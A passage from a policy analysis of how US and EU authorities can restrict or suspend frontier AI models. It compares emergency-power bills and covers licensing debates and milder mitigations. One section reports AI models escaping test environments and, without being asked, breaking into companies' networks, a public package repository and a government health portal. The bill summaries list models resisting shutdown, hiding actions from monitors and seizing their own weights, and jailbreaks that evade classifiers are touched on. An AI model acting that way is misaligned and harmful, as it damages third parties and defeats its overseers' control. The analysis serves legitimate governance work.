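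The other 28 are emails to AI companies, plus one letter from Commerce, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September, an average of one every three days. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. So developers apparently propose customers, and officials decide which of them may use a model early.

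The practice continued after the dispute over Fable 5 ended, and for almost seven weeks after the date on the framework. The index does not show which models the messages concerned. The messages it lists may end in September only because officials did not search for later ones.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and there is no public sign of an order against either. It is unknown whether officials asked for changes to them before release.

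### Whether this is licensing

Critics with very different politics say that the government now licenses AI models in practice. The longest version of the argument is the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The June order made later requests hard to refuse.

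Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks this version may be worse than formal licensing, which he also dislikes. The Food and Drug Administration has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and a company can dispute them. Londoño argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that an AI developer has neither protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody knew in June what approval required, apparently not even the administration.

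The administration denies that it approves releases. When reporters wrote that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July: "No such permission is required or granted." Citing the June executive order, the official said that decisions about a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing is voluntary.

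This is legally correct about GPT-5.6, since no statute or letter stopped OpenAI from releasing the model to everyone on 26 June. The company also had its own reasons to cooperate. It had been working with officials on the release since before the June order, and Altman has said that he likes government testing if it is "understandable, fair and quick".

The answer is much weaker as a description of how companies have to behave. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw its models, and a binding order followed within about a day. Kessler later reminded Congress that companies know his bureau has such tools. The government's own index, which describes clearances for named customers, is also awkward for the White House.

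For now, "licensing in practice" fairly describes the position of the few companies at the frontier, though it does not apply to open models or to developers whose systems are too weak to interest the reviewers. A proper test of the description would need a developer to decline the review and release a very capable closed model anyway without facing consequences, but none appears to have tried.

In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, its legal authority, and the process by which a company could get notice, present evidence and appeal (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that poses an unacceptable risk, a distinction the June order blurred.

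The senators feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but a business that lost Fable 5 overnight has an obvious motive to keep a model that the US government cannot switch off.

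### Break-ins that led to no order

In July, developers began disclosing that their models had broken into real computer systems, usually during tests. These break-ins were more serious than anything in Amazon's report, because the models attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to.

In the case the senators cited, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and compromised another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because strict safeguards made American models refuse too much of the work.

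Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models, which treated their environment as a simulation although it was mistakenly connected to the live internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in at another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

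No US agency appears to have issued an order over any of these incidents or publicly said it was considering one. The senators warned that the government "cannot be passive", but they asked for clear rules and did not call for a suspension. In October, Anthropic itself cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

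Part of the explanation is legal, because Commerce used a power over exports, and a developer that tests its own model on its own machines is not obviously exporting anything. Cutting off foreign customers' access would not have prevented a break-in that started inside the laboratory. The developers had also stopped the tests by the time they disclosed them, and a failure in a test does not show that a paying customer could cause the same harm.

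Those reasons make the lack of an order understandable, but they also show how narrow the threshold for acting is in practice. Officials have restricted models when they feared how others might use them: Fable 5 after a jailbreak, Mythos 5 perhaps because of one partner's links to China, and GPT-5.6 because of its strength. They have not suspended any model for something it did on its own. If demonstrated capability were enough to justify an order, an unprompted break-in at a real company should have counted for more than code that exploited a flaw in a test.

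Politics may also have played a part, since Anthropic's relations with the administration had improved by then. But officials also took no action against OpenAI, Google or Meta, so favour towards Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. Lutnick had reserved the right to act against Anthropic if circumstances changed. In September, a month after the company began disclosing break-ins by its models, he declared that it had done what he asked.

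## July to December 2026: laws and bills that would set rules for suspension

American officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without a law written for AI models. The European Union has such a law, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against model developers since 2 August 2026. Between July and December, members of Congress proposed four bills that would let the US government stop a dangerous model. None had become law by 4 December.

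### The European recall power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores this request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can demand measures that reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most capable models. Article 93 does not set that condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". This difference has limited effect because EU law generally requires officials to choose the least onerous measure that works, so a developer could challenge a recall in the EU courts by arguing that a better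 filter would have been enough.

The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this wait in urgent cases. It can open a "structured dialogue" first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lutnick's settlement with Anthropic was similar, but he set no criteria for judging whether the company had kept its promises.

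The Commission could not have used Article 93 during the June suspension because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. By early December it had held those powers for four months, with little or no record of their use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power. The Secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

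Under the House text, the Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
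- The developer or operator loses control, for example because the model pursues a goal they did not intend or gets hold of its own weights.

The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It covers them only if the company also earns at least $500 million a year from them and offers them through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes weights would apparently be exempt. The exemption is realistic because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies, but it leaves out the models that are hardest to control.

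Orders would have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

An opinion piece on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the break-ins that developers disclosed in July. It describes shutdowns in an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event", but the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system misbehave) or "other structured testing", and the break-ins mostly happened during tests.

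The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model attacking strangers on the internet has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company would also have a reasonable argument. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a model affects outside systems.

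Officials might also hear about an incident too late, because the bill would give companies 15 days to report it, almost as long as the June suspension lasted. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give them seven days.

### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The other three bills are broader. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

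Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the **FRONTIER Act** on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to two House committees. Under the July text, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also face assessments by private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

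The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in one of several ways, such as helping with a cyber weapon or evading its developer's control. Under the text's unusual standard, a developer has reduced the risk enough when the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

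*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the July bill would give officials a lot of information but let them act only on large events. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no harm. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the head of that office without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. An official who owes the job to the Secretary would find it hard to refuse if the Secretary wanted a model suspended or kept available.

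Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the new version adds an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

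Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff used them. It could therefore apply to a model that never leaves the laboratory, which export law can hardly cover. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

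*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this authority would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could therefore halt a model as dangerous before most of the rules for judging danger had taken effect.

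Eleven AI bills in Congress cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

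The sponsors have changed their position on state law faster. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. None of the three Commerce bills would override stronger state laws. California's recommendations in November included a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, so the state and federal governments could eventually have separate powers to shut down the same model.

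### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei called for a power to block risky models, with protection against favouritism, and Anthropic followed up by privately showing members of Congress a draft bill. Politico obtained the draft in October, and the company confirmed it was genuine.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to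 halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The judge and the outside evaluators protect against favouritism. An official who disliked a company would have to persuade two independent parties. The evaluators are the weaker protection, because developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

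Anthropic also benefits from a high threshold, since it had just lost two products to an order that set no threshold. Anthropic did not invent the numbers, though. Politico found that the wording mirrors California's AI laws, and the July FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers.

### The texts compared

A dash marks a detail that the published descriptions cited here do not give.

| Text | Who may act | Trigger | Target | Evidence and notice | Duration | Review |
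|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | A recall is "necessary and appropriate" | A model | Stated grounds; normally ten working days to respond | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | A model, an account or a pattern of use | A finding after consulting two other officials; no advance notice | No fixed limit | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
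| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July, since revised) | Commerce Department | Apparently an imminent catastrophic risk | A model | Incident reports and outside assessments | — | — |
| MONITOR Act (announced in December) | Commerce Department | Release requires approval | A model | Tests by independent organisations | Until approval | — |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger, or unacceptable risk before release | A model | Tests by government evaluators | — | — |
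| Anthropic's draft | A judge, after a report to Commerce | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A model | Evaluators' report within 72 hours | — | The judge decides before the order |

None of these laws or bills provides for a single order restricting a capability across the whole industry. The FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act would at least apply the same rules to every developer above a certain size or level, which the June order did not do.

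Bureau of AI objects that terms like "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" require judgement rather than measurement. Definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that officials still have no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident under a 2022 cybersecurity law.

### Measures short of switching a model off

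A developer can limit a hosted model in several ways without withdrawing it.

**Limiting request rates.** The developer caps how many requests an account can send. An automated attack that needs 6,000 attempts to find a working jailbreak would take an hour at 100 requests a minute, but 25 days at 10 an hour. An attacker with ten accounts could cut the 25 days to two and a half, and the cap doesn't prevent a dangerous answer on the first try.

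A model only produces text. To run a program or open a web page, it writes a command in a set format, and other software, called a tool, carries out the command. Disabling the tool stops the model from acting by itself, but a user can still copy the code the model writes and run it. Business customers often run these tools on their own machines, where the developer has less control.

The developer can tighten a classifier by lowering the score at which it blocks requests, which is quick, or by retraining it, which takes longer but can be more precise. If the classifier blocked everything scoring 40 or more and a jailbreak lowered a request's score to 30, a new cut-off of 30 would catch that request, but it would also block every ordinary request scoring between 30 and 40.

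**Restricting users.** The developer can require proof of identity or admit only listed organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

The developer can fall back to an older, weaker model for some or all requests. Anthropic's own applications already did this with blocked Fable 5 requests, so software built on Fable 5 could have kept working on 12 June, at lower quality, if the developer had set up the fallback in advance.

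The Kill Switch Act comes closest to naming all of these measures. It lists slowing a model down, cutting off accounts, disabling or restricting a capability (which would include a tighter classifier), suspending the model, and moving work to an earlier version. But most of that list describes what companies should be able to do, which the Secretary only has to consider requiring.

An emergency order under the bill must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This is weaker than a duty to use the narrowest measure that works. A full shutdown might be proportionate to a $100 million loss even if disabling one tool would have been enough to prevent another such loss. EU law imposes the stricter duty. The term "mitigation measures" in Article 93 is broad enough to include every step above.

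The July FRONTIER Act lets outside assessors prescribe corrective action, which could mean any of these steps. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act provides for approval or refusal, while the SAFE AI Act includes a power to block release, limits on capability growth and minimum levels of human oversight. They mention no duty in any of the three acts to try smaller measures first. Such a duty would be easy to add and would have made a difference in June, when officials went from phone calls to a worldwide licence requirement in about a day.

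### The June facts under two of the bills

On the public evidence, the Homeland Security Secretary could not have suspended Fable 5 under the Kill Switch Act. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model, and nobody died or lost $100 million. The model answered people who had tricked its classifiers, but it did not hide anything from its monitors or pursue a goal of its own.

The reported suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak would not have changed this without evidence of serious damage. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill mainly for models that misbehave, but in June the government was worried about people misusing a model.

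The case is harder to decide under the FRONTIER Act's July definition of catastrophic risk. Officials would have had to show a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, for example because Fable 5 gave "not publicly available" help with a cyber weapon. But Kimi K2.7, a public model, had matched everything in Amazon's report.

However, the bill's exception for public information only counts sources "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A government lawyer could argue that what Kimi or GPT-5.5 can do is therefore irrelevant. Anthropic's lawyers would reply that help anyone can get from a public model is publicly available in the ordinary sense. The two clauses support different readings, and the drafters should decide which they meant, because under the first reading the test would ignore how much more a model can do than other models.

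Even under the government's reading, officials would have needed evidence of a catastrophic risk, and Amazon's report alone would probably not have been enough. The result would probably have been the same under Anthropic's draft bill.

### A review agency and limits on its power

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser argues that Congress should create a permanent AI security review agency with its own proportionate emergency remedies. Rasser also wants safeguards against industry capture, adequate funding, and a way for allied countries to recognise one another's reviews. Such recognition could have let Britain's AI Security Institute keep access to a model it had just helped to test.

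The usual objection is that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the events of June already looked like capture, because one company's unvalidated claims about another company's product led to a public order. This is a good reply about Amazon's role, but it does not fully answer the worry about politicians. A president who appoints the agency's head can influence its findings, so the statute would have to protect the head from dismissal.

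The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Whatever law the government uses, the Center wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, for open models as well as closed ones. It worries about what officials could demand in secret. They could make a release depend on a model's answers about politics, or hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The Center does not allege that either has happened.

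The Kill Switch Act meets only part of this standard. It provides for court review and a report to Congress, but its orders could last indefinitely, and the government would not have to publish its reasons. A fixed expiry date would help with both problems, because officials would have to justify the order again to renew it. Fourteen days might be enough for testers to reproduce a jailbreak and for a developer to retrain a classifier. Anthropic was back online in 18 days, although negotiations took up some of that time.

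### A published export control instead of private letters

The Commerce Department could improve the situation without waiting for Congress by publishing a control that applies to every developer, as Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested. In export law, this would usually mean creating a new classification, which is an entry on the public list of controlled items with its own licensing rules.

A company could then check a model before launch, as with the chip thresholds. Officials could also write exceptions for allied governments, trusted partners and a developer's own foreign staff, as they did for encryption in the 1990s.

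A classification would not settle whether answering a prompt counts as an export, which was the weakest part of the June order. Commerce would need to say openly that it was changing its advice on cloud services, or wait for the Remote Access Security Act. It would also need to choose a measure that developers cannot easily design around, and the history of Nvidia's chips suggests the first attempt would need revising. Private letters would still be useful in an emergency, provided each one expired unless a published rule replaced it.

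### The danger in a built-in switch

An attacker who gained control of a switch that lets the government stop a model could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the model, or threaten to do so. Similar access points at phone companies have attracted spies. In 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone networks and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

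For ordinary hosted models, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could already switch off Fable 5 and did so within hours. The Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the company and gives the government none of its own, so the main new risk is a forged or mistaken order. Officials and developers can reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and confirming each order through a separate channel.

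The objection is much stronger for models running on a customer's own systems, because the developer would have to build remote access that doesn't exist now. Claude Gov runs on Pentagon systems that Anthropic cannot reach, and in February the Pentagon complained that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Read literally, the Kill Switch Act would require Anthropic to be able to do that, because the Act has no exception for government copies.

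The bill's timetable makes careless design more likely. Homeland Security would have 90 days to require the shutdown capability but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for using it. The standards should come first. The Secretary would at least have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but that requirement would not oblige anyone to avoid the disruption.

### The case against licensing

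Licensing has a clear advantage over recalls because a refusal comes before anyone depends on the model. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would have had to decide on Fable 5 before 9 June, and no customer would have lost a working product three days later.

Licensing would delay every covered model, including the harmless ones. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a regulator would have had to review three models from one company in about five months. Licensing could also delay the repair of a jailbreak if a retrained classifier needed new approval.

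A regulator also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a June proposal that would require Commerce's testers to evaluate each frontier model but give them no power to block it. If the testers missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of testers could let models out before their evaluation was finished. Without the deadline, a backlog would hold up models that nobody had decided to ban.

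Critics also fear favouritism. A licensing office makes many more decisions than an emergency office, and officials could use each one to reward a friendly company or extract a concession. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal would limit this, but large developers would still be able to afford the process more easily than small ones.

Licensing would do little about foreign open models. It also comes too early to address dangers that appear after release, when users find a new jailbreak or connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. A government that licensed every frontier model would still need a power to suspend one, with its own trigger, time limit and way to challenge the suspension in court.
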